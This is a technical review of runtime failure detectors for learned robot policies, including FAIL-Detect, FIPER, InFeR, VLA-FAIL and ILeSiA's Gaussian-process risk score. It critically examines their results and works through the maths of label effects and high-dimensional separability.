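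The typicality score is only a partial repair. When the normal data were Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, it stayed between 0.487 and 0.518 on four of the five unfamiliar datasets. The score also depends on finding each image's neighbours among the other test images. That suits a benchmark with thousands of house numbers, but a robot that sees a hand for the first time has no other images of hands to group it with.

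### Networks that disagree

An *ensemble* measures unfamiliarity by training $M$ copies of a network from different random starting weights and comparing their outputs. With $\bar f(x)$ as the average output, a common score is

$$s_{\mathrm{ens}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \|f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\|^2$$

Training pushes the copies towards the same answers on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. They may still agree on a wrong answer, since they share an architecture and training data. Copies of a robot policy may also disagree about a normal scene if the robot could pass an obstacle on either side. Running $M$ networks takes about $M$ times as much computation as running one. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their experiments because of this extra computation, and because an earlier study found that random network distillation worked better.

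*Random network distillation* (RND) needs only two networks. The first, $g$, has random weights that never change, so its output for any given input is arbitrary but fixed. The second, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce those outputs on normal data. The score is the remaining error:

$$s_{\mathrm{RND}}(x) = \|f_\theta(x) - g(x)\|$$

The outputs of $g$ have no meaning, so the second network can only learn them from examples, and it should make larger errors where it had no examples. This depends on its size and training. If it generalises too well, it will also match $g$ on faults, and if it is too weak, it will make errors on normal frames. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) give $g$ four layers and the second network six, so that it can fit the normal data.

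The standard deviation of a GP belongs to the same family of scores.

### Robot detectors that learn only from success

Xu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute built FAIL-Detect and used it to compare nine scores directly. They trained the scores on successful demonstrations and set the thresholds from successful runs of the policy. The four simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a rod, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame. In some runs of each task, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through.

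The score that did best overall, logpZO, uses a flow to map the observation $O$ (image features and joint readings) to a noise vector $Z$, then takes $\|Z\|^2$ as the score. It omits the second term of the flow's log-likelihood, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. Across 16 comparisons (four tasks, two camera conditions and two accuracy measures), logpZO came first in nine or ten; the paper gives both counts. RND came first in two and PCA-kmeans in none.

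Despite this record, logpZO has the weakness that typicality tests address. In the nut task an observation contains 274 numbers, so if the flow has learned well, $\|Z\|^2$ should be close to 274 for normal observations. A value of 50 would be very unusual, but FAIL-Detect raises an alarm only for high values, so it would rate that observation safer than normal ones. Xu and colleagues do not report such cases, and they may be rare in practice.

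The paper's headline accuracy is about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. This is *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm. The figures average the results of the best-performing score in each case, which was chosen after the results were known. An engineer has to choose one score in advance and should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

The real-robot tests also show how a harmless change can make these scores less accurate. Two arms had to set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill with a towel. The training data contained white and grey towels, but the test used a green one. One of the two policies still succeeded in 76% of 50 runs with it. Yet with thresholds set in familiar conditions, most of the scores became much less accurate in the altered real-world scenes, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues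 say that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That may be true of some runs, but an operator who only wants a clean table would still get many false alarms.

The logpZO score often rose just as the nut slipped from the gripper or the hammer fell, which was too late to prevent the failure. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera image, so a high detection rate in this study is weaker evidence than it first appears that the scores can detect faults from images.

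#### Requiring two warnings

FIPER, the detector of Römer and colleagues, attempts to separate harmless novelty from failure by also looking at the robot's planned actions. It applies RND to the policy's image features and adds up the scores over a short window of recent steps. It also samples a batch of possible action sequences from the policy and measures their *entropy*, which is high when the samples spread over many different actions. The alarm sounds only if both values exceed their thresholds:

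$$\text{alarm} = (\eta_O > \gamma_O) \wedge (\eta_A > \gamma_A)$$

where $\eta_O$ is the summed observation score, $\eta_A$ the summed action score, and $\gamma_O$ and $\gamma_A$ are their thresholds.

Entropy is a better score than variance when a robot can choose between equally good actions. Suppose we sample eight actions from a policy and sort them into eight possible bins. If four samples land in one bin on the left and four in one bin on the right, the variance is large but the entropy is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If each sample lands in a different bin, the entropy is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. The first pattern is typical of a robot with two good options, while the second suggests that the policy doesn't clearly favor any action.

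The experiments covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). The detectors learned from 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Score | Sorting | Stacking | Push T | Pretzel | Push chair | Average |
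|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| logpZO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| RND on image features | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Action entropy | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| FIPER (RND and entropy) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

No observation score is best on every task. PCA-kmeans is the best of the three on stacking but is at chance on the chair task, where it raised an alarm at the very start of the runs. All three are close to chance on the T-pushing task, where the experimenters changed the object's shape and size. That change makes the image unfamiliar whether or not the policy can still do the task. Action entropy does better there because it responds to the policy's uncertainty about what to do.

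FIPER requires both warnings, so it misses every failure that either of its parts misses, but it raises fewer false alarms. It detected 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs, while a detector that needed only one of the warnings found every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. A false alarm rate of 35% is still high for a robot that usually succeeds. A stricter threshold lowered it to 16%, but the share of failures detected fell to 72%, and the average alarm came 47% of the way through the time allowed instead of 30%. Römer and colleagues prove a bound on false alarms that covers the stricter threshold but not the one that gave 91% detection. They also chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same five tasks, which probably makes all the figures in the table a little too favorable.

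#### Building the score into the policy

InFeR, from Wang and colleagues, puts the unfamiliarity score inside a navigation policy. It retrains the policy to reproduce the demonstrated steering commands while keeping the KL score low on the training images. Keeping the score low makes the encoder discard information that the steering commands don't need. At run time, a high KL score means the image has an unusual code. The system traces the score back through the encoder to find the part of the image responsible, and uses that location to turn or back away.

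The training data were 30 hours of people driving a robot remotely. The main test used 180 ten-second recordings, half normal and half with a failure at the eighth second. The failure was a black camera image, a blocked path, or a person or object suddenly close by. The best version of InFeR outperformed RND, a normalising flow and the autoencoders. However, when they used the KL score, variational autoencoders that never saw the steering commands detected failures about as well as some versions of InFeR. Learning from actions helped more with locating the problem than with detecting it. In one scene, InFeR highlighted a closed door across the robot's path, while the autoencoder highlighted the texture of the floor.

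Wang and colleagues then ran ten trials of each failure type on a Boston Dynamics Spot. InFeR detected every black image, every dead end, every case of clutter that trapped the robot and nine of the ten close obstacles. These trials measured detection and recovery but gave no false alarm rate. In the recordings, chairs and tables sometimes caused the same version of InFeR to raise an alarm too early. Most of the staged faults also took up much of the image, unlike a peg turned by 40 degrees.

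#### Watching a large policy's activations

VLA-FAIL applies the Mahalanobis distance to a VLA's activations just before its final layer. A VLA plans a sequence of actions at once and has one vector of activations for each step of the plan. Seligmann and colleagues fit a separate mean and covariance matrix for each step $j$ and take the largest squared distance:

$$s(o) = \max_j \; (f_j(o) - \mu_j)^\top \Sigma_j^{-1} (f_j(o) - \mu_j)$$

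These policies generate actions from random noise, so the same image normally produces different activations each time. VLA-FAIL removes this variation by computing the activations with one fixed noise sample.

A second score measures how much successive plans disagree. If the policy plans ten movements, carries out four and plans again, the last six movements of the old plan overlap with the first six of the new one. The score is the average difference between them, divided by the robot's speed and smoothed over time. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold, whereas FIPER requires both of its scores to pass.

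Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs, X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, on six real tasks with roughly 80 runs each. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Unlike AUROC's chance level, the chance level of this area depends on how often the robot fails, so the two measures are not comparable.

The paper also reports results for RND and a version of logpZO on the same activations as the Mahalanobis distance. The three averaged 0.92, 0.90 and 0.91 on X-VLA, and 0.73, 0.76 and 0.72 on $\pi_{0.5}$. The differences are small, and the Mahalanobis distance needs no extra training. Changing the features mattered far more, as RND's result on $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 0.73 to 0.49 when it used activations with varying noise. Keshtmand and colleagues found much the same with photographs, so an engineer with limited time should probably work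 on the features before trying another score.

The evidence for combining the two scores is weaker than the paper suggests. Averaged over the six real tasks, plan agreement alone reaches about 0.94 on X-VLA and 0.83 on $\pi_{0.5}$, while the combination reaches 0.94 and 0.77. On a kitchen task with $\pi_{0.5}$, adding the Mahalanobis distance lowered the result from 0.99 to 0.74. The case for adding the distance is stronger when the robot repeats a failed action in a loop, because each plan may agree with the last. The distance can also warn earlier because it needs no smoothing. Computing both scores added only one to three milliseconds to each planning step.

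### Faults that look familiar

Most of the faults in these studies changed the image noticeably or made the robot move erratically. A scene that looks familiar but is wrong for the task, such as the door that is still closed at the end of a run, does neither. If a normal run lasts 300 frames and the door is closed for the first 200, closed doors make up two-thirds of the normal data, so a door that is still closed at frame 290 will get a low score. A threshold that changes over the run, as in FAIL-Detect, helps little, because the score has to be high before any threshold can raise an alarm.

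A detector can account for the stage of the task by modelling $p(x \mid t)$, the probability of image $x$ at frame $t$. For an image of a closed door, this probability is high at frame 50 and almost zero at frame 290. This works if every run follows the same schedule. But a robot that sometimes needs two attempts may reach frame 290 with the door still closed and succeed a moment later.

Scores based on actions can also miss failures. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. If someone asks for the red cup and the robot smoothly picks up the blue one, the image may be ordinary and the successive plans may be consistent. Sentinel, a system in Agia's dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore combines a check on the consistency of actions with a *vision-language model*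 (VLM), which answers in words about images, to notice when a task is not progressing. A consistency check is useless for an arm that replays one recorded motion, as in the peg example, because the plan never changes.

Even a good score only rises steadily with the peg's angle, and recordings of straight pegs contain no information about the 30-degree limit. A threshold low enough to stop the arm at 35 degrees may also stop it at 25, unless a failed grasp or a person's label shows where to set the threshold.

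## How one labelled fault changes a risk score

A person's label can change the risk score itself as well as the threshold. Vanc and colleagues' system, ILeSiA, fits a Gaussian process (GP) to frames that a supervisor has labelled safe or risky. The score follows the label near a labelled frame, but rises far from all labelled frames because the GP has no data there. ILeSiA can therefore classify known faults and also flag scenes unlike any it has learned from, which the two classical approaches do separately.

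### From a camera frame to an alarm

The Franka Panda arm replays the demonstrated motion relative to the object, so if someone moves the object between runs, the arm's path moves with it and the camera view stays much the same. The camera supplies a frame every 50 milliseconds, and ILeSiA takes about 35 milliseconds to score one.

The autoencoder compresses each frame to 12 numbers, $h_1$ to $h_{12}$. ILeSiA adds a thirteenth, the normalised time $\alpha = i/N$, where $i$ is the frame's position in a run of $N$ frames. The input to the risk model is then

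$$o = (h_1, \dots, h_{12}, \alpha)$$

Because the arm replays one fixed motion, a given time $\alpha$ always corresponds to the same stage of the task. ILeSiA can therefore use $\alpha$ to score a closed door differently at the end of a run than at the start, even though the 12 latent numbers are nearly identical.

The GP measures how similar two inputs are with the function

$$k(o,o') = \sigma_p^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{d=1}^{13}\frac{(o_d-o'_d)^2}{\lambda_d^2}\right)$$

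Each of the 13 numbers has its own length scale $\lambda_d$. The *prior deviation* $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the GP's prediction before it has any labelled frames. Safe frames are labelled 0 and risky frames are labelled 1.

For a new frame, let $k_*$ be the list of its similarities to the labelled frames, $K$ the table of similarities among the labelled frames, $y$ their labels and $\sigma_n^2$ the noise variance. The GP predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$:

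$$\mu = k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_p^2 - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the labels $y$, with weights that depend on the similarities. The second formula does not include the labels, so for fixed length scales, a labelled frame reduces the uncertainty around it by the same amount whether the supervisor called it safe or risky.

The risk score adds the two and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1:

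$$r = \min(1, \max(0, \mu + \sigma))$$

ILeSiA raises an alarm when $r$ exceeds 0.5, the midpoint between the two labels. Vanc and colleagues found no benefit in tuning this threshold or setting separate thresholds for the mean and the standard deviation. The alarm rule can be expressed as a probability, although $r$ itself is not the probability of a fault. The GP's prediction is a normal distribution, and about 16% of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation above its mean. The alarm therefore sounds when, under the GP's prediction, the underlying value has more than about a 16% chance of being above 0.5.

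After an alarm, the arm pauses and the supervisor confirms or rejects the fault, using a keyboard or buttons on the robot. The supervisor can also stop the arm if the detector misses a fault. ILeSiA then attaches the label to the camera frames and refits the GP. Refitting took 16 to 36 seconds per skill in the experiments. The supervisor can silence a false alarm caused by a new shadow in the same way, by labelling the scene as safe.

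For a run with a fault, Vanc and colleagues prefer to use only the frames the supervisor explicitly labelled, since nobody can say exactly when the fault began or ended. If a run finishes without any risk flag, all its frames count as safe. If both the detector and the supervisor miss a fault, its frames therefore enter the training data as safe, and the same fault will probably get a lower score next time.

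### A worked example with two labels

An example with one latent number shows how far the effect of a label spreads. The numbers below are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments. Suppose the prior deviation and the length scale are both 1 and there is no noise. The course notes *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes* give the noise-free form of the prediction, which is the formula above with $\sigma_n^2 = 0$.

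The supervisor first labels one safe frame, at position 0. Its label is 0, so the mean is 0 everywhere and the score is just the standard deviation:

$$r(x) = \sqrt{1 - e^{-x^2}}$$

This equals 0.5 when $x^2 = -\ln 0.75$, or $x \approx \pm 0.54$. Only frames farther than 0.54 from the safe frame raise an alarm. With this single label, the score depends only on distance from the safe frame, so ILeSiA amounts to a one-class detector.

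The supervisor then labels a fault at position 2. Write $a = e^{-x^2/2}$ for a new frame's similarity to the safe frame, $b = e^{-(x-2)^2/2}$ for its similarity to the fault, and $c = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ for the similarity between the two labelled frames. The predictions become

$$\mu = \frac{b - ca}{1-c^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{a^2 - 2cab + b^2}{1-c^2}$$

The table compares the scores before and after the fault label.

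| Position | Score with the safe frame only | Score after the fault label at 2 | Effect on the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Alarm both times |
| −0.6 | 0.55 | 0.46 | Alarm disappears |
| 0 (safe frame) | 0.00 | 0.00 | No alarm either time |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.57 | Alarm appears |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Alarm both times |
| 2 (fault) | 0.99 | 1.00 | Alarm both times |

The safe zone now reaches only 0.39 towards the fault, down from 0.54, as intended. On the far side, however, it extends from 0.54 to 0.65. Its total width falls only from 1.07 to 1.04, so the label mostly shifts the zone away from the fault.

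The widening happens because the GP treats the two frames as slightly related. With only the fault label, it would predict a risk of 0.135 at position 0. The safe frame's label is lower, so the GP lowers its mean around position 0 to fit it. On the side away from the fault, the fault label has almost no influence to offset this, and the mean falls to about −0.08 at position −0.6. The standard deviation there barely changes, so the alarm at −0.6 disappears even though nobody has labelled a frame on that side.

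The label also adds nothing at the fault itself, where the score was already 0.99. A fault this far from the normal data, such as a hand covering half the image, will stop the robot before anyone labels it.

A label matters much more for a fault that looks nearly normal. Suppose the fault lies at 0.4 instead. A badly turned peg, for example, might lie this close to a straight one in latent space. Its score before labelling is 0.38, so the robot continues and the grasp fails. Labelling the fault raises its score to 1 and reduces the safe zone on that side from 0.54 to 0.19.

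The side effect also becomes much larger. On the side opposite the fault, the safe zone grows from 0.54 to about 1.99, and the score at −1 falls from 0.80 to 0. The mean must rise from 0 at the safe frame to 1 at the fault, a distance of 0.4. Because the GP assumes a smooth function, this steep slope continues past the safe frame, taking the mean well below zero. If the latent number encodes the peg's angle, labelling one peg turned too far clockwise could make the detector less likely to flag pegs turned anticlockwise.

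Noise reduces this effect only somewhat. With a noise variance of 0.1, the safe zone on the far side would still grow from 0.44 to about 1.3. More safe frames on that side would help by holding the mean near zero, and a labelled fault there would help more. With only these two frames and a fixed prior deviation, refitting the length scale would remove the slope, but it would also shrink the safe zone until almost every new frame raised an alarm. This is because two close frames with opposite labels suggest a function that changes quickly, so the best-fitting length scale shrinks towards zero.

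### How the labels set the detector's reach

The example kept the prior deviation and the length scale at 1. In the journal version of ILeSiA, Vanc and colleagues fit the prior deviation and all 13 length scales to the labelled frames, so the labels also determine how unfamiliar a scene must be before it raises an alarm.

#### The prior deviation

Far from all labelled frames, the mean tends to 0 and the standard deviation tends to $\sigma_p$, so the score tends to $\sigma_p$ as well. Around a single safe frame, the safe zone extends to a distance of

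$$\lambda \sqrt{-\ln\left(1 - \frac{1}{4\sigma_p^2}\right)}$$

on each side. For a length scale of 1, this is 0.54 when the prior deviation is 1 and 1.09 when it is 0.6. As $\sigma_p$ approaches 0.5, the distance grows without limit. Below 0.5, novelty alone can never raise an alarm, however strange the image.

An earlier version of the paper by Vanc and colleagues avoided this by fixing the prior deviation at 1, so that the score would approach 1 far from the data. The journal version fits the value instead, so that guarantee no longer holds.

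Fitting goes wrong if every label is safe. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. When all the labels are 0, the log-likelihood reduces to

$$\log p(y) = -\frac{1}{2}\log\det(K + \sigma_n^2 I) + \text{constant}$$

The determinant shrinks if the prior deviation falls towards zero or if the length scales grow until all frames count as alike. Fitting therefore pushes the GP towards predicting 0 everywhere with very little uncertainty, which would make it score a hand the same as an empty workbench. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (2022) proves that if noiseless data differ from the prior mean only by a constant, the best-fitting length scale is infinite and the predictive uncertainty vanishes. ILeSiA's model includes noise, so the theorem does not apply to it exactly, but the determinant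 has the same effect.

ILeSiA starts in this situation, with a single demonstration in which nothing went wrong. Vanc and colleagues report that the estimator would then always predict "safe", and they solve this by adding all-black and all-white images labelled as risky. They don't explain the failure, but the likelihood above is a plausible reason. The GP can fit a label of 1 only if its mean can rise to 1 somewhere, which rules out infinite length scales and a prior deviation of zero.

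The black and white images are a small case of *outlier exposure*, training a detector with examples known not to be normal. They are easy to make, and no normal frame of the task looks like them. With them, even the version trained on one fault-free demonstration has some examples labelled as faults, though nobody had to stage a real fault.

A few artificial faults may not be enough if the safe frames greatly outnumber them. Suppose that $n$ labelled frames lie far apart in latent space, that $m$ of them are risky, and that there is no noise. The best-fitting prior deviation is then

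$$\sigma_p = \sqrt{m/n}$$

With one risky frame in two, the prior deviation is 0.71. With one in four, it is exactly 0.5, and with one in ten it is 0.32, too low for novelty to raise an alarm. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so each counts for less than the formula assumes, and the raw proportions of frames in ILeSiA's data cannot be used in it directly. Still, the formula suggests that if a robot in daily use adds thousands of uneventful runs to its training data and faults are rare, the fitted prior deviation could drift downwards and make the detector less sensitive to new faults. Vanc and colleagues do not give the values they fitted. A simple precaution would be to fix the prior deviation at 1 again, or at least to check that it stays well above 0.5.

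#### The length scales

The fitted length scales determine which latent numbers affect the score. If a number does not help predict the labels, its length scale grows, and differences in that number barely affect the score. Vanc and colleagues describe this as deciding which features the model can safely ignore.

Ignoring a feature is safe for the faults in the training data but may not be for novel ones. Suppose a hand changes only one latent number, by 3 units, and that number never mattered for any labelled fault. With a length scale of 1, the score around a single safe frame would be 1.00. With a length scale of 10, it would be

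$$\sqrt{1 - e^{-(3/10)^2}} \approx 0.29$$

and the robot would carry on. In practice a hand probably changes several latent numbers at once, which makes a complete miss less likely.

One label can make a large difference for the closed door. Suppose all the labelled frames except the black and white images are safe, and the length scale for time has settled at 2. If the nearest labelled frame is a closed door at $\alpha = 0.05$ and the 12 latent numbers match, a closed door at $\alpha = 0.95$ gets a score of 0.43 and raises no alarm. Once the supervisor labels the late closed door as risky, the GP has two nearly identical images with opposite labels. Time is the only input that can explain the difference, so the fit has to shorten the length scale for time. At a length scale of 0.3, the early frame alone would give the late one a score of 1.00, so it would no longer make the late one look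 safe.

Training length also affects detection. Vanc and colleagues typically train for more than 400 epochs and warn that stopping before 200, at their learning rate, can leave poor length scales and weaken the detection of novel faults. A model with this problem could presumably still pass a test on seen faults, because labelled frames fix the score near those faults.

### Results on three skills

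Vanc and colleagues tested ILeSiA on an electronic task board built for a robotics competition, using three skills: Pick Peg, Open Door and Place Peg. The seen faults were a door in the wrong state, a missing or misaligned peg, a badly placed peg, and a cable caught in the gripper after a picking attempt. The novel faults were human hands and clutter such as tangled cables.

The training data consisted of one demonstration per skill, recorded by hand, and 18 autonomous runs in total. At least one autonomous run per skill was safe, and the others had staged faults. The test data consisted of 90 runs with faults seen in training and 30 with novel faults. Checks covered two segments of each run, the start for the conditions the task needs and the end for its outcome, so the results may not include false alarms in the middle of a run.

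They compared the GP with a small neural network and with logistic regression, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Method | Pick Peg | Open Door | Place Peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on seen faults | GP | 91.8 | 99.3 | 94.6 |
| Accuracy on seen faults | Neural network | 90.5 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Accuracy on seen faults | Logistic regression | 71.2 | 69.3 | 79.7 |
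| Detection of novel faults | GP | 84.2 | 92.3 | 73.9 |
| Detection of novel faults | Neural network | 39.5 | 28.2 | 52.1 |

On seen faults, the GP and the neural network perform similarly on the two peg skills, and the GP leads by about eight points on Open Door. Logistic regression does much worse, possibly because it can only draw a flat boundary, while the other two can draw curved ones. In Open Door, a closed door is safe at the start and risky at the end, and the reverse is true of an open door. If the inputs were just the door's state and the time, a flat boundary could classify at most three of these four combinations correctly.

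The GP caught 85 of 100 novel faults: 32 of 38 in Pick Peg, 36 of 39 in Open Door and 17 of 23 in Place Peg. The neural network caught 38 of the same 100. That gap is far too large to be due to chance in a few cases, but the rates for single skills are less certain. One more miss in Place Peg would lower the GP's rate there by over four percentage points.

The seen-fault percentages don't correspond to whole numbers in this way. The paper's table lists 60 samples per skill, and no whole number out of 60 gives 99.3%. Vanc and colleagues probably calculated these figures from individual frames. Frames from the same recording are very similar, so thousands of them are much weaker evidence than thousands of separate runs would be.

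A fault detection rate also has to be read with the false alarm rate, because a detector that always raised an alarm would catch all 100 novel faults. The GP's high accuracy on the seen-fault runs shows that it did not always raise an alarm. For Open Door, where a third of the test runs failed, Vanc and colleagues report that the GP caught every fault and raised one false alarm.

The false alarm rate for the other skills is harder to work out. Under the heading of false alarms, Vanc and colleagues report a "negative predictive value" on Pick Peg of 91.8% for the GP and 99.9% for the neural network. This term usually means the share of "safe" verdicts that are correct, which depends on missed faults and not on false alarms. By that definition, about one in twelve of the GP's safe verdicts would have been wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly full recall they report on the same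 skill. They may have treated "safe" as the positive class or used the term for a different measure. Under any of these definitions, the neural network did better than the GP on Pick Peg by this measure.

The baselines also limit what the novel-fault result shows, because a GP with an uncertainty term should easily beat an ordinary classifier on novel faults. Vanc and colleagues did not test a one-class score, such as the nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance, on the same latent vectors. With a single safe frame, the GP's score ranks new frames in the same order as their distance from that frame, so a plain distance score might have caught many of the same hands and cables. The GP's advantage is that it handles both novel and labelled faults with one model, but the neural network's results on seen faults suggest that a distance score combined with an ordinary classifier could be a strong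 competitor.

### Adding one recording at a time

Vanc and colleagues also trained the Pick Peg detector on one, two, three and four videos and tested each version on 35 runs with 8,600 frames. With one video, the detector missed the seen kinds of fault but still detected the hands. The second video helped it detect risky frames, and the third and fourth helped it recognise the remaining safe frames as safe. With all four, it reached 92% accuracy and nearly 100% recall.

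This fits the worked example well. A frame showing a hand lies far from the normal frames, like the fault at position 2, so it raises an alarm without a label. A frame showing a misaligned peg can fall inside the safe zone, like the fault at 0.4, and the detector then needs a label to catch it. The example may also explain why the later videos were needed, since a fault label close to normal frames can shorten the length scales and cause false alarms until more safe frames fill in the surrounding area. The paper does not confirm that this happened, and differences between runs might explain the need just as well.

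Some of the evidence for learning from corrections is more informal. Most of the remaining errors on seen-fault tests were false alarms on runs that differed from the training data. After Vanc and colleagues added a few such runs to the training set, accuracy rose to nearly 100%, apart from some frames that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. The interactive loop should work this way, but the paper does not make clear whether the new figure excludes the added runs. If it includes them, part of the gain comes from testing the model on its own training data.

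### How well the tests support the one-example claim

According to the abstract of the journal version, known and novel faults can be detected reliably "using only a single example for each new fault". An example here is one recording, or a labelled part of one, and two seconds of labelled video at 20 frames per second contain 40 frames. The GP's training sets contained between 1,670 and 4,050 frames per skill. Labelling them takes the supervisor little work, because they label stretches of video instead of single images, but the sets hold far more data than the one frame in the worked example.

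The experiments with hands and tangled cables used no labelled examples of those faults. They support the stronger claim that the detector can often catch some novel faults without any example, but they do not test the effect of adding one. To test that, the experimenters would have to label a single recording of a hand, refit the GP, and measure how many other hands it then catches and how many false alarms it raises. The 15 novel faults that the GP missed would be especially informative, because those are the ones a label could help it catch.

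The three skills had 18 training runs in total for seen faults, with between 4 and 10 each. If one skill had 4 and another had 10, the third had 4. Pick Peg had 4, at least one of them safe, so the detector probably learned some Pick Peg faults from only one or two recordings. This and the improvement from the second video are the best evidence for the claim. Open Door probably had 10 runs, since its training set has the most frames. The detector did best on Open Door's main fault, a door in the wrong state, and may have learned it from several recordings.

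The test conditions also favoured the detector. Vanc and colleagues recorded all the videos in a laboratory, where lighting changes and camera shake were not a concern, and the arm replayed the same path each time. Normal frames at a given stage of the task therefore look almost the same, which makes a hand easy to notice. Normal images would vary more in a factory with windows. The supervisor could label each new lighting condition as safe, but would then need to provide labels for harmless changes as well as for faults.

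The autoencoder may have been trained on some of the test data. Vanc and colleagues exclude only the executions with novel faults from its training set. Read literally, this leaves in the 90 test runs with seen faults, although they may have meant only the training runs. The autoencoder uses no labels, so it would not have passed the test labels to the GP. But bad reconstructions caused some of the detector's errors, and an autoencoder trained on the test images would reconstruct them better than new ones. The reported accuracy on seen faults might then be too high. The comparison with the neural network would still be fair, since both methods used the same latent vectors. The recordings of hands and cables were excluded under either reading.

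In the example test runs plotted in the paper, the arm kept moving after an alarm so that the experimenters could record the score for the whole run. This is a sensible way to measure detection, but the results don't show how many failures pausing the arm would have prevented or how often a supervisor would have had to respond. If the alarm sounds only as the gripper closes, a correct detection may come too late to save the grasp.

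## Why a single example can be enough

A labelled fault is useful if it helps the detector recognise the next fault of the same kind. Vanc and colleagues did not test this for hands or cables, but there are good mathematical reasons to think one example can sometimes be enough. In a space with many dimensions, a very simple rule can usually separate one fault from an enormous amount of normal data. Whether the same rule also catches later faults depends on how those faults are arranged around the first one. In experiments on photographs, researchers have trained detectors with a single abnormal image.

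"Few-shot" can also refer to a shortage of normal data. In *Few-Shot One-Class Classification via Meta-Learning*, Frikha, Krompaß and colleagues (2020) build detectors from a few normal examples and no anomalies. A robot that records its own uneventful runs is seldom short of normal data.

### Separating one point from millions

In a plane, a straight line cannot separate a point in the middle of a cluster without taking some of its neighbours too, but in high dimensions hardly any points are in the middle. The volume of an $n$-dimensional ball is proportional to the $n$-th power of its radius, so in 100 dimensions the inner ball with 90% of the radius holds only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, of the volume. A point drawn at random from the ball therefore almost always lies near the surface, where a flat cut can isolate it.

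Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, turn this into a precise statement. Draw $M$ points $x_1, \dots, x_M$ independently and uniformly from the ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and choose a cutting distance $t$ between 0 and 1. The rule for isolating the last point measures how far each point extends in the direction of $x_M$, and flags any point that extends farther than $t$. The probability that this flags $x_M$ and nothing else is at least

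$$1 - t^n - \tfrac{1}{2}(M-1)(1-t^2)^{n/2}$$

The proof adds up the ways in which the rule can fail. The rule misses $x_M$ if that point lies within distance $t$ of the centre, which has probability $t^n$. It wrongly flags another point if that point lies in the cap that the flat cut slices off the ball. To bound the size of the cap, let $v$ be the unit vector in the direction of $x_M$. Every point $x$ in the cap satisfies $x \cdot v > t$ and $\|x\| \le 1$, so

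$$\|x - tv\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2t\,(x \cdot v) + t^2 \le 1 - t^2$$

The cap therefore fits inside half of a ball of radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$, so a random point falls in it with probability at most $\frac{1}{2}(1-t^2)^{n/2}$. The total probability of failure is at most the sum of these probabilities over the other $M-1$ points.

Suppose there are 100 dimensions and a billion points, and $t = 1/\sqrt{2}$. Then $t^n$ and $(1-t^2)^{n/2}$ both equal $2^{-50}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-16}$. The probability of failure is at most about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, so one flat cut will almost certainly isolate the chosen point from the other billion. Gorban and Tyukin also consider isolating every point from all the others in this way. With 2.7 million points in 100 dimensions, the probability that this is possible is above 99%.

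The number of dimensions matters a great deal. In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) drew 10,000 random points from a cube and from a normal distribution, and counted the points that could each be separated from the rest by a flat cut through that point. The table gives the median share of such points over 50 repetitions, next to the theoretical lower bound for a ball.

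| Dimensions | Lower bound, ball | Measured, cube | Measured, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

Vanc and colleagues' robot detector uses 12 latent numbers, near the bottom of this range. With 4,000 normal frames, about the size of its largest training set, and the best choice of $t$, the formula guarantees only a 63% probability of separation. In 50 dimensions, the same calculation gives more than 99.999%. The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that one example is enough for such a short code. A 12-number code could still be useful, because the GP's boundaries are curved and real faults are not random points in a ball.

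Real data also violate the theorem's assumptions, because successive video frames are not independent and latent vectors do not fill a ball evenly. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of the theorem that allows the past data to be any finite set of points in the ball. Only the new point has to be random, and its distribution can be far from uniform. In one example with 100 dimensions, the distribution's density can be up to 37,600 times the uniform density, and the new point is still separable from almost $7 \times 10^{13}$ others with a probability of 99%.

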